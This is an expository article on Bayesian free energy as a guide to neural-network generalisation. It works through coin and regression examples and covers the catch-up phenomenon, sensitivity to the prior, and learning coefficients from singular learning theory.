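# Bayesian free energy and the generalisation of neural networks

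## What are free energy and generalisation?

The Bayesian free energy of a statistical model is minus the logarithm of its marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to a set of data, averaged over the possible settings of its parameters. Physicists use the same formula for the free energy of a system at a fixed temperature. Neural network researchers are interested in Bayesian free energy because they can define it from the model and training data, without a test set. Several research groups propose it, or a quantity derived from it, as a guide to generalisation, which is how well a trained network does on data outside its training set.

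### Training loss and test error

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as w. It takes an input x, such as an image, and returns an output, such as a label. Training adjusts w to make the outputs agree with n examples that come with the right answer y. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write the quantity that training reduces as an average over those examples:

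L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here f is the network and ℓ is the penalty for its output on one example. This average is the training loss. The usual way to lower it is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples, moves the weights a short step downhill, and repeats. Test error is the same kind of average, or the share of wrong answers, on new examples from the same source.

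A low training loss does not guarantee a low test error. In *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, David MacKay plotted training error against test error for a hundred networks of varying complexity on one interpolation problem. The networks that fitted the training data best did not have the lowest test error. The older remedy of keeping the network small is also unreliable, because test error often falls as a network grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the network can first fit the training set perfectly, and then falls again. Huang and Deng review this pattern, which is called double descent. Neither the training loss nor the number of weights is therefore enough to rank networks, and free energy is one candidate for a better measure.

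### Prior, likelihood and posterior

To define it one has to read the training loss as a statement about probability. Suppose that the network, with weights w, gives a probability to each possible answer. The probability it gives to the whole training set D is then the likelihood, p(D|w). Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, defines the loss Lₙ(w) as minus the average log probability per example, so that for independent examples

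nLₙ(w) = −log p(D|w)

with natural logarithms, here and throughout. The left-hand side is the total training loss. Many everyday losses already have this form. Squared error corresponds to the assumption that the right answers scatter around the network's output with Gaussian noise, as MacKay explains. Weight decay, the common penalty on large weights, corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

The prior, φ(w), is a probability distribution over weights before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the distribution after the data:

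p(w|D) = p(D|w) φ(w) / Z

Weights that fit the data well gain probability, and the others lose it. The Bayesian forecast for a new input averages the forecasts of all weight settings w, each in proportion to its posterior probability. The Bayes generalisation error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution and this posterior-averaged prediction. The KL divergence is the average log ratio of two probabilities, and it is zero only when the distributions agree. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, and the test error of that single network is a different quantity from the Bayes generalisation error.

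### The marginal likelihood and its logarithm

The Z in Bayes' rule looks like a mere normalising constant. It is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence:

Z = ∫ p(D|w) φ(w) dw

F = −log Z

Watanabe calls F the Bayes free energy. Choosing the model with the smallest F is the same as choosing the one with the largest marginal likelihood.

F depends on the architecture, the prior and the data set. It is not a property of a trained network, because the integral runs over all possible weights, including vast regions that no training run would visit. Changing the prior changes F even if the architecture stays the same, so MacKay counts one architecture with two different priors as two models. Restricting the integral to a neighbourhood of one trained solution gives a local free energy, which has its own uses but may rank networks in a different order from the global one.

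Papers define free energy differently. Here, F is a total, so it grows with the number of examples, whereas LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, divide it by the sample size. *Optimising data for modelling neuronal responses* (2018) uses "free energy" to mean the log evidence itself, which has the opposite sign, so a higher free energy is better in that paper.

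### Fit and complexity

A short derivation shows what F charges for. Rearrange Bayes' rule to put Z on its own, and take minus the logarithm of both sides:

F = nLₙ(w) + log [ p(w|D) / φ(w) ]

This holds at every w to which the posterior gives some probability. The left-hand side does not depend on w, so averaging over the posterior leaves it alone and turns the right-hand side into

F = (average total training loss under the posterior) + KL(posterior ‖ prior)

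The first term measures fit. The second, which statisticians call complexity, measures how much the data had to change the distribution over weights. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence for the Normal-Gamma Distribution* (2016) derives the same split for the log evidence, as accuracy minus complexity. In a model with a million weights, those that the data leave exactly where the prior had them add nothing to the complexity, so this term is very different from a fixed penalty per weight.

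The posterior also minimises the sum of the two terms. Any other distribution q over weights gives a sum larger than F by exactly the KL divergence of q from the posterior. This larger sum is the variational free energy, and *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) uses its difference from F to judge how accurate an approximate posterior is.

MacKay split the evidence in a slightly different way, starting from the single best setting of the weights instead of the posterior average. If the posterior has one sharp peak, then Z is roughly the height of the peak times its width:

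Z ≈ (likelihood at the best fit) × (posterior width / prior width)

The second factor is the Occam factor, named after the principle that one should not prefer a needlessly complex model. With a flat prior, it is the fraction of the prior's weight space that remains plausible given the data. MacKay notes that it penalises models with many weights that can vary over a large range, and models that need fine tuning to fit the data.

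### A worked example with a coin

Two models of a coin illustrate all of this. The first fixes the probability of heads at one half and has no free weights. The second has one weight, the probability of heads, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. The data are a particular sequence of 10 flips with 7 heads.

Under the fair-coin model every sequence of 10 flips has probability 1/1024, so F = 10 log 2 = 6.93. For the second model the integral is

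Z = ∫ w⁷(1 − w)³ dw = 7! 3! / 11! = 1/1320

and F = log 1320 = 7.19. The fair coin comes out ahead, though only just: it makes the sequence about 1.3 times as probable. With 70 heads in 100 flips, the same proportion, the order reverses.

| Data | Model | Average training loss | KL divergence | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 | Fair coin | 6.93 | 0 | 6.93 |
| 7 heads in 10 | Uniform prior | 6.55 | 0.64 | 7.19 |
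| 70 heads in 100 | Fair coin | 69.3 | 0 | 69.3 |
| 70 heads in 100 | Uniform prior | 61.6 | 1.7 | 63.3 |

At 10 flips, the free weight improves the fit by 0.38 but adds a complexity penalty of 0.64. At 100 flips, the improvement is about twenty times larger, at 7.7, while the penalty is less than three times larger, at 1.7. The flexible model then makes the sequence more than 400 times as probable as the fair coin does.

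Calculating F with the Occam factor gives the same totals. The best-fitting bias for the short sequence is 0.7, with a training loss of 6.11, well below the fair coin's. The marginal likelihood is 0.34 times the likelihood at that bias, so the Occam factor adds 1.08 to the loss, which again gives an F of 7.19. For 100 flips, the factor is 0.11.

None of these figures is a test error. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the flexible model's posterior-averaged probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12, or 0.67, slightly closer to 0.5 than the best-fitting 0.7. If the coin is fair, the Bayes generalisation error of that prediction is 0.059 per flip, and the fair-coin model's is zero. If the true bias is 0.7, the flexible model's error drops to 0.003 and the fair-coin model's rises to 0.082. Each model's F is the same in both cases, because it depends on the ten observed flips and not on the coin's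 true bias. Linking F to test error therefore requires a further argument about how data sets typically turn out.

### The correspondence with statistical physics

In statistical physics, a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T occupies each of its states with probability proportional to exp(−energy/T). The sum that normalises these probabilities is the partition function, also written Z, and the free energy is −T log Z. The posterior has this form, with the total training loss as the energy and T = 1. The table follows LaMont and Wiggins's mapping between physical and statistical terms, with T = 1.

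| Statistical physics | Bayesian network |
|---|---|
| State of the system | One setting of the weights |
| Energy of a state | Total training loss |
| Number of states in a region | Prior volume of a region of weights |
| Frozen-in disorder, such as impurities | Training data |
| Boltzmann distribution | Posterior |
| Partition function Z | Marginal likelihood Z |
| Free energy | F = −log Z |
| Entropy | Minus the KL divergence of posterior from prior |

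Entropy is the entry that most needs an example. Suppose that a share V of the prior volume all has the same total loss E, and that the rest of weight space fits too badly to matter. Then Z = V exp(−E) and

F = E − log V

which is the physicist's energy minus temperature times entropy. Take one region with loss 10 that fills a thousandth of the prior, and another with loss 8 that fills a millionth. Their free energies are 16.9 and 21.8. The second region fits better, and yet the posterior puts more than a hundred times as much probability on the first.

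The correspondence is algebraically exact if the loss is minus a log likelihood and the prior integrates to one. Every identity that follows from the form of Z then carries over. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the standard identities from physics, in which the first derivative of log Z with respect to inverse temperature is minus the mean energy and the second is the variance of the energy. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) gives an explicit example, in which the model is linear in the weights and the loss is squared error plus a quadratic weight penalty. Its partition function equals a Gaussian likelihood integrated against a Gaussian prior, up to a constant factor. This factor can be ignored as long as the noise level and the width of the prior stay fixed, but a comparison of F between models that differ in either must include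 it.

The same algebra allows more than one definition of temperature. LaMont and Wiggins take the energy to be the loss per example and the inverse temperature to be the sample size, which leaves the exponent in Z unchanged. The other convention takes the total loss as the energy and multiplies it by a separate factor β. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) states that β = 1 in this notation gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Other values define other distributions, which have their own uses.

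For a network trained with SGD, the correspondence is only an analogy. A physical system reaches the Boltzmann distribution by exchanging energy with its surroundings for long enough. SGD has no such surroundings, but it does have noise from the random choice of batches. Huang and Deng point out that this noise varies with direction and with the current weights, so the process need not settle into a Boltzmann equilibrium. They add that the loss is not an energy function in the strict physical sense, since it depends on the data and typically shifts when the training protocol changes. The claim that a trained network is a sample from the posterior is therefore an empirical hypothesis, and the table above provides no evidence for it.

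Karl Friston's free energy principle is a separate subject from the free energy of a network's weights, despite the shared name. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) describes the principle as a theory of the brain built on the variational free energy of an approximate posterior over the causes of an observation.

### Early history

Scientists first used the marginal likelihood to test hypotheses. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the central idea, giving a general law its own lump of prior probability, to three articles that Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys published between 1919 and 1923. In 1932 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane applied it to two genes of the plant *Primula sinensis*. The prior probability that the genes lie on different chromosomes is 11/12, and if they do, exactly half the offspring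 should show a "cross-over". If they share a chromosome, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to a half. Haldane supposed 160 cross-overs among 400 seedlings and needed the same integral as in the coin example, here 160! 240!/401!. This result is nearly 390 times as probable if the genes share a chromosome, so the probability that they lie on different chromosomes falls from 11/12 to 0.028.

Jeffreys made this into a general method in papers of 1935 and 1936 and in his book *Theory of Probability* (1939). The ratio of two marginal likelihoods later became known as the Bayes factor. Its logarithm is the difference between two free energies.

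MacKay brought the method to neural networks in the early 1990s, building on a framework that he credits to Stephen Gull and John Skilling. He estimated the evidence for each network with the Laplace approximation, which treats the posterior as a Gaussian around the trained weights. When he plotted the evidence for his interpolation networks against their test error, the correlation was, in his words, "extremely good". It became much poorer when he forced all the weights to decay at the same rate, a prior that did not suit the problem. The abstract of *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) likewise limits the good correlation to models well matched to the problem. In the conference paper, MacKay wrote that a theoretical connection between evidence and generalisation was "not yet established".

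Physicists, including E. T. Jaynes, had noticed the similarity between Bayesian inference and statistical mechanics well before this. In 1997 Balasubramanian, in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, wrote the posterior probability of a whole family of models as a partition function, with one over the number of data points as the temperature and the data as the disorder. A large data set therefore corresponds to a low temperature. The first term of the low-temperature expansion is the fit to the data, and the next is an Occam penalty of half the number of parameters times the logarithm of the sample size, followed by smaller corrections. The Fisher information measures how sharply the model's predictions change with its parameters. The basic expansion assumes that there is a single best setting of the parameters and that the Fisher information there is positive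 in every direction, which is commonly untrue of neural networks.

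## Why would a low free energy mean good generalisation?

The theoretical case for free energy starts from the product rule of probability. The probability of a whole data set is the probability of its first example, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

p(D) = p(x₁) × p(x₂|x₁) × … × p(xₙ|x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x stands for a whole example. For a network that predicts labels, each factor is the probability of a label given its input and the earlier examples. Each factor is a forecast averaged over the posterior, so F, which is minus the logarithm of their product, is a sum of forecasting losses. In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) describe the marginal likelihood as a measure of how well a model predicts each data point from those before it. No forecast uses the data it predicts, so F can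 contain information about new data without a test set.

In the coin example, after h heads in k flips, the flexible model forecasts heads on the next flip with probability (h + 1)/(k + 2). Suppose seven heads come first, then three tails. The model gives the heads probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, 6/7 and 7/8, and the tails 1/9, 2/10 and 3/11. The product of these probabilities is 1/1320, the same value as the integral. The product would be the same if the flips came in a different order, though the individual factors would change.

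Because the order of the examples doesn't matter, one can also average over all orders. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (Fong and Holmes, 2019) proves that this turns the log marginal likelihood into a sum of cross-validation scores, which measure how well a model fitted to part of the data predicts the rest. The sum includes every size of held-out set, from one example to all n, and the identity holds whether or not the model is true.

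F also measures code length. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) explains that an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. F divided by log 2 is therefore the number of bits needed to encode the examples in order, using a forecast for each one based on those before it. The ten flips take 10 bits under the fair-coin model and 10.4 under the flexible one.

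### The rise in F from one example to the next

Write Fₙ for the free energy of the first n examples and Zₙ for their marginal likelihood. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, start from the ratio Zₙ₊₁/Zₙ, which is the forecast probability of example n + 1. Therefore

Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ = −log p(xₙ₊₁|x₁, …, xₙ)

Now suppose that the examples are independent draws from one true distribution. The average of the right-hand side over the next example has two parts. One is S, the entropy of the true distribution, which is the loss that would remain for someone who knew that distribution exactly. The other is the Bayes generalisation error Gₙ. Averaging over training sets as well gives

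E[Gₙ] + S = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ]

This formula is exact at every n and does not require the model or the prior to be correct. Its form varies between papers. *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (2023) gives it as above, while *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* omits S because its Gₙ is the whole expected loss. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025) keeps the training set fixed and averages only over the next example. Nagayasu and Watanabe give the correct formula in their introduction, but a later equation in their paper has the wrong sign in front of S.

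With no data F is zero, so adding up the increments gives

E[Fₙ] = nS + E[G₀] + E[G₁] + … + E[Gₙ₋₁]

A learning curve plots expected error against the number of training examples. The expected F is the area under this curve plus nS, which is the same for every model, so the model with the smaller area has the lower expected F. For ten flips of a coin with bias 0.7, nS is 6.11. The area is 0.62 for the flexible model and 0.82 for the fair coin, which makes their expected free energies 6.73 and 6.93. A model with a low expected F has a low Bayes generalisation error on average over all training-set sizes from 0 to n − 1. This connects free energy to generalisation, but it is weaker than a statement about the error at size n.

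Lyle, Schut and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection*, interpret the area as training speed, since a model that needs few examples to forecast well has a small area. Lotfi and colleagues object that a model can improve faster than its rival and still have the higher F if its first forecasts are bad enough, and they construct a pair of Gaussian models as an example. The dispute is partly about what "speed" means. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) distinguishes the area from the number of steps a model needs to reach some chosen loss, and points out that no single choice of loss reproduces the ranking by area for all pairs of models.

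### The Occam factor and thinly spread probability

The other argument that a low F should mean good generalisation is Occam's razor. In a regular model, the posterior settles into a single Gaussian peak. The peak's width along each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the Occam factor (posterior width over prior width). The coin's Occam factor, for example, is about √10 times smaller after 100 flips than after 10. Each weight therefore adds about ½ log n to F, plus a constant that depends on the width of the prior.

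MacKay explains why this penalises flexibility by considering all the data sets that a model could have produced. Their probabilities must sum to one, so a model that can produce many kinds of data can give only a little probability to each. The flexible coin model gives each of the eleven possible head counts the same probability, 1/11 or 0.091. The fair coin model favours counts near the middle, with a probability of 0.246 for five heads, 0.117 for seven and 0.001 for ten. Seven is close enough to the middle that the fair coin model still gives it a higher probability than the flexible model does.

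Lotfi and colleagues compare two regression models, a straight line through the origin with one weight and a polynomial with a hundred weights. Every weight has a standard Gaussian prior. If the data lie on a line, both models can fit them, but functions drawn from the polynomial's prior are very rarely straight, so its marginal likelihood is much lower.

This reasoning is sound for comparing hypotheses before anyone has fitted them. Lotfi and colleagues accept it for that purpose, and cite the orbit of Mercury, where general relativity has a higher marginal likelihood than its early rivals because it could not have explained many other orbits. They object that someone who picks a model for its predictions wants to know about the posterior. A prior that covers a wide range of functions gives the observed data a low probability, but the posterior can still predict very well if a few examples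 rule out nearly all of those functions.

### The level of F and its slope

F is the total of all the losses so far, and the expected loss on the next example is the amount F is expected to increase when that example is added. A model with a higher F can therefore be better at predicting the next example. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the fair-coin model has a slightly lower F than the flexible model. But if the true bias is 0.7, the flexible model has the lower expected loss on the eleventh flip, at 0.613 compared with 0.693.

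Some of this disagreement is chance. The difference formula is about averages, and the figures above show that the flexible model has the lower F on average over sequences of ten flips from this coin. But individual sequences vary a great deal, and the fair coin has the lower F in about 62% of them. These include the sequences with six or seven heads (47% of the total), even though the flexible model predicts the next flip better after those sequences.

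Even on average, the model with the lower F can have the higher expected loss on the next flip. For a coin with a bias of 0.6, which is harder to tell from a fair one, the flexible model has the lower expected loss from about 23 flips onwards. Its average F stays above the fair-coin model's until about 72 flips, because F also includes the losses from its poor early forecasts.

Van Erven and colleagues named this the catch-up phenomenon and demonstrated it on the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. They compared a model that predicts each character from the one before it with a model that uses the previous two. The one-character model predicts better for roughly the first 100,000 characters, by which point its total code is about 40,000 bits shorter. After that the two-character model predicts better, but its total code becomes shorter only at about 310,000 characters. For the 210,000 characters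 in between, choosing by F would select the worse predictor, which uses about 0.19 more bits per character on average.

Lotfi and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression problem where one of the models was correct. They generated data from a sum of sine and cosine waves up to order 9, and compared an order-9 model with one that stopped at order 3. The order-9 model predicted better with more than about 50 data points, but F was lower for the order-3 model until there were 297. At 100 points the difference in F was 24.9, which corresponds to odds of tens of billions to one in favour of the order-3 model. This happened because the prior gave all the waves coefficients of similar size, whereas the high-frequency waves in the true function were small. With a prior that matched the true function in this respect, the order-9 model made nearly the same predictions after 50 points as with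 the original prior, and it also had the lower F.

### How much the prior matters

Fong and Holmes isolated the effect of the prior in a simpler experiment. They drew 100 points from a straight line with noise and calculated the marginal likelihood of constant, linear and quadratic models under three prior variances for the coefficients other than the intercept. The table gives the free energies.

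| Prior variance | Constant | Straight line (true) | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 158.8 | 155.6 | 156.1 |
| 1 | 158.8 | 156.3 | 157.8 |
| 10,000 | 158.8 | 160.8 | 166.9 |

With the widest prior, the constant has the lowest F. The Occam factor explains the size of the change. Increasing the variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times wider, which should add log 100, or 4.6, to F for each coefficient. F rises by 4.5 for the straight line and 9.1 for the quadratic. Widening the prior further would raise both without limit, even though the 100 data points almost completely determine the fitted line under any of these priors.

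The early forecasts cause the problem. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms in F come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. When they scored only the forecasts made after the first 10% of the data, the straight line scored best under all three priors. The conditional marginal likelihood of Lotfi and colleagues also drops the early terms.

Lotfi and colleagues do not regard this sensitivity as a defect, since the marginal likelihood by definition measures how probable the data are under the prior. They object only to its use as a proxy for generalisation. Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that catching up was a case of "garbage in, garbage out", and that the remedy was a better model or prior. They have a point, since a person who really believed in the two character models and their priors would have to give a catch-up as large as the one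 in *Dorian Gray* a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. Van Erven and colleagues answer that correct priors may be impossible to obtain in practice and that people work with wrong models all the time. Their answer is more relevant to neural networks than the Bayesians' objection, because the usual Gaussian prior on the weights is chosen for convenience and few people would defend it as a belief about the functions it produces.

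*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) gives another defence of the marginal likelihood: PAC-Bayes theorems turn a high value into a guarantee about performance on new data. This guarantee is an upper bound on the error, so when two models are compared, the one with the smaller bound can still have the larger error.

### When the two rankings agree

If one model's expected learning curve lies below another's at every training-set size, it has both the smaller area under its curve and the smaller error, so on average the two rankings agree. They can disagree only if the curves cross. ICLR Blogposts' *On Bayesian Model Selection* traces crossings to two properties of a model: how well its prior suits the data, which determines how fast it learns, and how close it can get to the truth, which determines where its curve levels off. A model that is better in both respects ranks higher on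 both criteria. The rankings can disagree when the model that learns faster also levels off at a higher loss.

For large n the comparison becomes simple. Let L* be the lowest expected loss that any setting of the weights achieves, and d the number of weights. In a regular model, the expansions in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* reduce to

E[Fₙ] ≈ nL* + (d/2) log n

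expected loss on the next example ≈ L* + d/(2n)

Neural networks are not regular, so for them the learning coefficient replaces d/2. The expansions hold even if the model is wrong, provided that there is a single best setting of the weights and the expected loss curves upwards from it in every direction. Models that are both singular and wrong can behave differently.

If two models differ in L*, the first term eventually dominates in both expressions, so both criteria favour the model with the lower L*, even if neither model is correct. If L* is the same for both, each criterion favours the model with fewer weights. ICLR Blogposts reaches a similar conclusion by arguing informally that F per example and the loss on the next example tend to the same limit, but warns that a neural network may require an impractically large amount of data.

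The two expansions also show the range of n over which F and predictive accuracy rank two models differently. Suppose the larger model has k more weights and an L* that is lower by δ. It predicts better once n exceeds k/(2δ). Leaving aside the constant terms, it has the lower F only once n exceeds (k/(2δ)) log n, which is larger by a factor of log n.

With a fixed, finite list of models, this delay eventually ends. If the true distribution belongs to one of them, the probability that selection by F chooses that model tends to one, under weak conditions. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests each example on a model fitted to all the others, often lacks this property. But if the list is infinite and none of the models is correct, though larger and larger ones come arbitrarily close to the truth, there is always a larger model that already predicts better but still has a higher F. Van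 Erven and colleagues cite results for many such cases in which leave-one-out cross-validation reaches the best possible rate of improvement, while selection by F is in general only guaranteed to come within a factor of log n of it. A series of ever larger networks trained on natural images or text seems closer to this case than to a finite list that contains the truth.

### From the Bayes average to one trained network

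The difference formula applies to the posterior-averaged forecast, not to the test error of a single network trained with SGD. In a regular model with large n, the Bayes forecast and the single best-fitting setting have the same leading error, d/(2n). Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, point out that this equality fails for singular models such as neural networks. The error of the best-fitting network still falls in proportion to 1/n, but with a different and generally larger constant than the Bayes average. Since F determines only the constant for the Bayes average, two architectures could rank one way under Bayesian averaging and the other way after ordinary training.

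Lyle and colleagues show that if one draws a single network from the posterior before each example, instead of averaging over all networks, the expected total loss exceeds F by the sum of the KL divergences between each posterior and the next. The excess is therefore largest when individual examples change the posterior a lot.

The choice of loss can also change the ranking. F is a sum of log losses, which are very large for confident mistakes, whereas researchers usually report test error as the share of wrong answers. An overconfident classifier can get few answers wrong and still have a high log loss, so even a perfect prediction of its log loss would be a misleading guide to its accuracy.

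## What replaces the parameter count in a neural network?

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is the large-n formula for a regular model, F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n, where L is the training loss per example at the best-fitting weights. At n = 10,000, the second term is 4.6 per weight, or 4.6 million for a network with a million weights. Murfet and colleagues point out that anyone who trusted the BIC would almost never choose a deep network. They add that the argument for using it on such networks contains a mathematical error, because it applies the Laplace approximation to models that are not regular. In Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, the learning coefficient λ replaces d/2. It can be far smaller than d/2, and it depends on the function that generated the data as well as on the network.

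### Why networks are not regular

In a regular model, different weights always give different predictions, and the Fisher information is positive in every direction. In a network of ReLU units, each unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying every weight that leads into one unit by any positive number, and dividing every weight that leads out of it by the same number, does not change the network's output. The loss is therefore constant along a curve through the original weights, and no amount of data will turn the posterior into a single Gaussian peak. Murfet and colleagues show that the Fisher information matrix of such a network is degenerate at every non-trivial setting of the weights.

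Rescaling removes only one direction per hidden unit from the count. Units that the true function does not need can have a larger effect. Such a unit adds nothing to the output if either its incoming or its outgoing weights are all zero, and the others can then take any value without changing the loss. The two cases give two flat sets of weights, which cross where all the unit's weights are zero. Near the crossing, the loss is not shaped like a bowl or a smooth valley, and points like this are the singularities that give the theory its name.

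### The volume of good weights

Let K(w) be the amount by which the expected loss at w exceeds its minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of weights with K(w) below ε. In a regular model this region is an ellipsoid whose width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so V is proportional to ε^(d/2). Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, define λ by the general law

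V(ε) ∝ ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0

Here λ is a positive rational number and m, the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. If m is 1, halving ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so specifying weights that are twice as accurate takes λ more bits. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases.

The volume law leads directly to the complexity term in F. After n examples, the posterior multiplies the prior by a factor of roughly exp(−nK(w)). Weights with K well below 1/n keep nearly all their probability, and those with K well above it lose nearly all of theirs. The share that survives is therefore about V(1/n), or n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm is

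λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

This is the Occam factor again, without the assumption of a Gaussian peak.

The curvature of the loss affects only the constant in V. If the loss becomes 100 times less curved in one direction, F falls by ½ log 100, or 2.3, whatever the value of n. If that direction becomes completely flat, λ falls by ½ and F falls by ½ log n, which grows without limit as n increases. Murfet and colleagues argue on these grounds that measures of "flat minima" based on the second derivatives of the loss are unsuitable for networks.

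### Three small cases

For a single weight with K = w², the condition K < ε gives an interval of length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. For K = w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

The two-weight case K = (w₁w₂)² arises, up to a constant factor, in the smallest linear network with a hidden unit. Its prediction is w₁w₂x, and the true output is zero apart from noise. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the weights with K < ε form a cross along the two axes, with area 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)). The exponent of ε gives λ = 1/2, and the logarithmic factor gives m = 2.

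The table compares the complexity terms at n = 10,000. The last column gives the exact value of −log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw for a uniform prior between −1 and 1. This value does not include the effect of noise in the training data.

| K(w) | λ | m | λ log n − (m − 1) log log n | (d/2) log n | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 4.61 | 4.61 | 4.73 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 2.40 |
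| (w₁w₂)² | 1/2 | 2 | 2.38 | 9.21 | 3.01 |

The parameter count is right for w², but it is twice the correct value for w⁴ and about three times the correct value for (w₁w₂)². In the last case, the formula is off by 0.6 because log log n grows so slowly that the corrections to it are still noticeable at 10,000 examples.

Larger models require a change of coordinates. Aoyagi (2025) gives the general rule in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*. Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees local coordinates u in which K is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) and so on, while the volume element contributes powers u₁^(h₁) u₂^(h₂) and so on. λ is then the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach it together. For example, K = w₁² + w₂² is a sum, but substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ gives K =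 u₁²(1 + u₂²) with a volume element of |u₁|. So k₁ = 1, h₁ = 1 and λ = 1, which equals d/2, as expected for a regular model. Such coordinates are difficult to find for a real network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that finds them for any polynomial in two weights.

### The free energy formula

The full formula, as *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) gives it apart from notation, is

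Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + Oₚ(1)

where w₀ is a setting of the weights with the lowest expected loss, and Oₚ(1) stands for a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Watanabe's WBIC, which estimates F by sampling, builds on the same theory.

The formula rests on several assumptions. The examples are independent draws from one distribution, the weights lie in a bounded region, and the prior is positive at the best weights. K must be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The ReLU function has a corner at zero, so ReLU networks need separate arguments. The last assumption, relatively finite variance, is about the log ratio of an example's probability under the best model to its probability under other weights. The mean of this log ratio must be at least a fixed positive multiple of its mean square. As Aoyagi notes, all the best weights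 then give the same distribution. This is automatic if the network can represent the truth exactly. Nobody can check the assumption for natural images or text, and it would fail if two networks with different distributions tied for the lowest expected loss.

Aoyagi also proves that any smooth prior that is positive at the best weights gives the same λ and m, so the prior's width affects only the remainder. That effect can still matter at realistic sample sizes. The widest prior in Fong and Holmes's experiment added about as much to the free energy per coefficient as the ½ log n term does at 10,000 examples.

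Different minima of one network can have different values of λ. Suppose a loss has two equally deep minima, one shaped like w² and the other like w⁴. After 10,000 examples, the posterior probability near the w⁴ minimum is about ten times that near the w² minimum. The λ of the whole model is the smallest of these local values. With a finite amount of data, a region with a slightly higher loss can also have more posterior probability. If its loss is higher by 0.001 per example but its λ is lower by 5, the formula gives it a lower free energy until n reaches about 54,500.

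### The λ/n law

Since the Bayes generalisation error Gₙ is the expected rise in F from one more example, minus the entropy S, the formula suggests that

E[Gₙ] ≈ λ/n

because λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n. This step is not a proof, since the bounded remainder could still change by more than λ/n between one example and the next. Murfet and colleagues cite separate theorems of Watanabe's for the law. They assume that the network can represent the truth exactly, in which case λ is at most d/2. If it cannot, but the variance condition holds, the error levels off at the smallest achievable divergence and λ/n is the excess above that level.

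The law also requires the exact posterior. Murfet and colleagues warn that with an approximate posterior, the free energy and the generalisation error may have different coefficients, as other researchers had already found for variational approximations to a network with one hidden layer. In their own experiment, Murfet and colleagues trained small networks, froze the early layers and averaged over a posterior for the final one or two. Sampling from that posterior gave lower errors than the single trained network. The Laplace approximations gave errors at least ten times higher than the other methods did.

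### Exact values for linear networks

A deep linear network has no activation functions, so it only multiplies matrices. It computes a function as simple as a single layer's, but its weights have a complicated geometry. Aoyagi's formula gives λ exactly from the layer widths and the rank r of the true matrix, which is the number of independent directions in its output. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) states the assumptions that the true function is linear and that the network can represent it.

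The table applies the formula to networks with ten units in every layer, no bias terms and a true matrix of rank 2.

| Layers of weights | d/2 | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 42 | 1 |
| 5 | 250 | 37.5 | 7 |
| 10 | 500 | 36 | 17 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 36 | 737 |

The single layer is a regular model, so λ equals d/2. Adding layers lowers λ even though it adds weights. In this example, λ stops falling at eight layers, while m continues to rise. Aoyagi calls the fall in λ with depth one theoretical reason why deep linear networks are effective.

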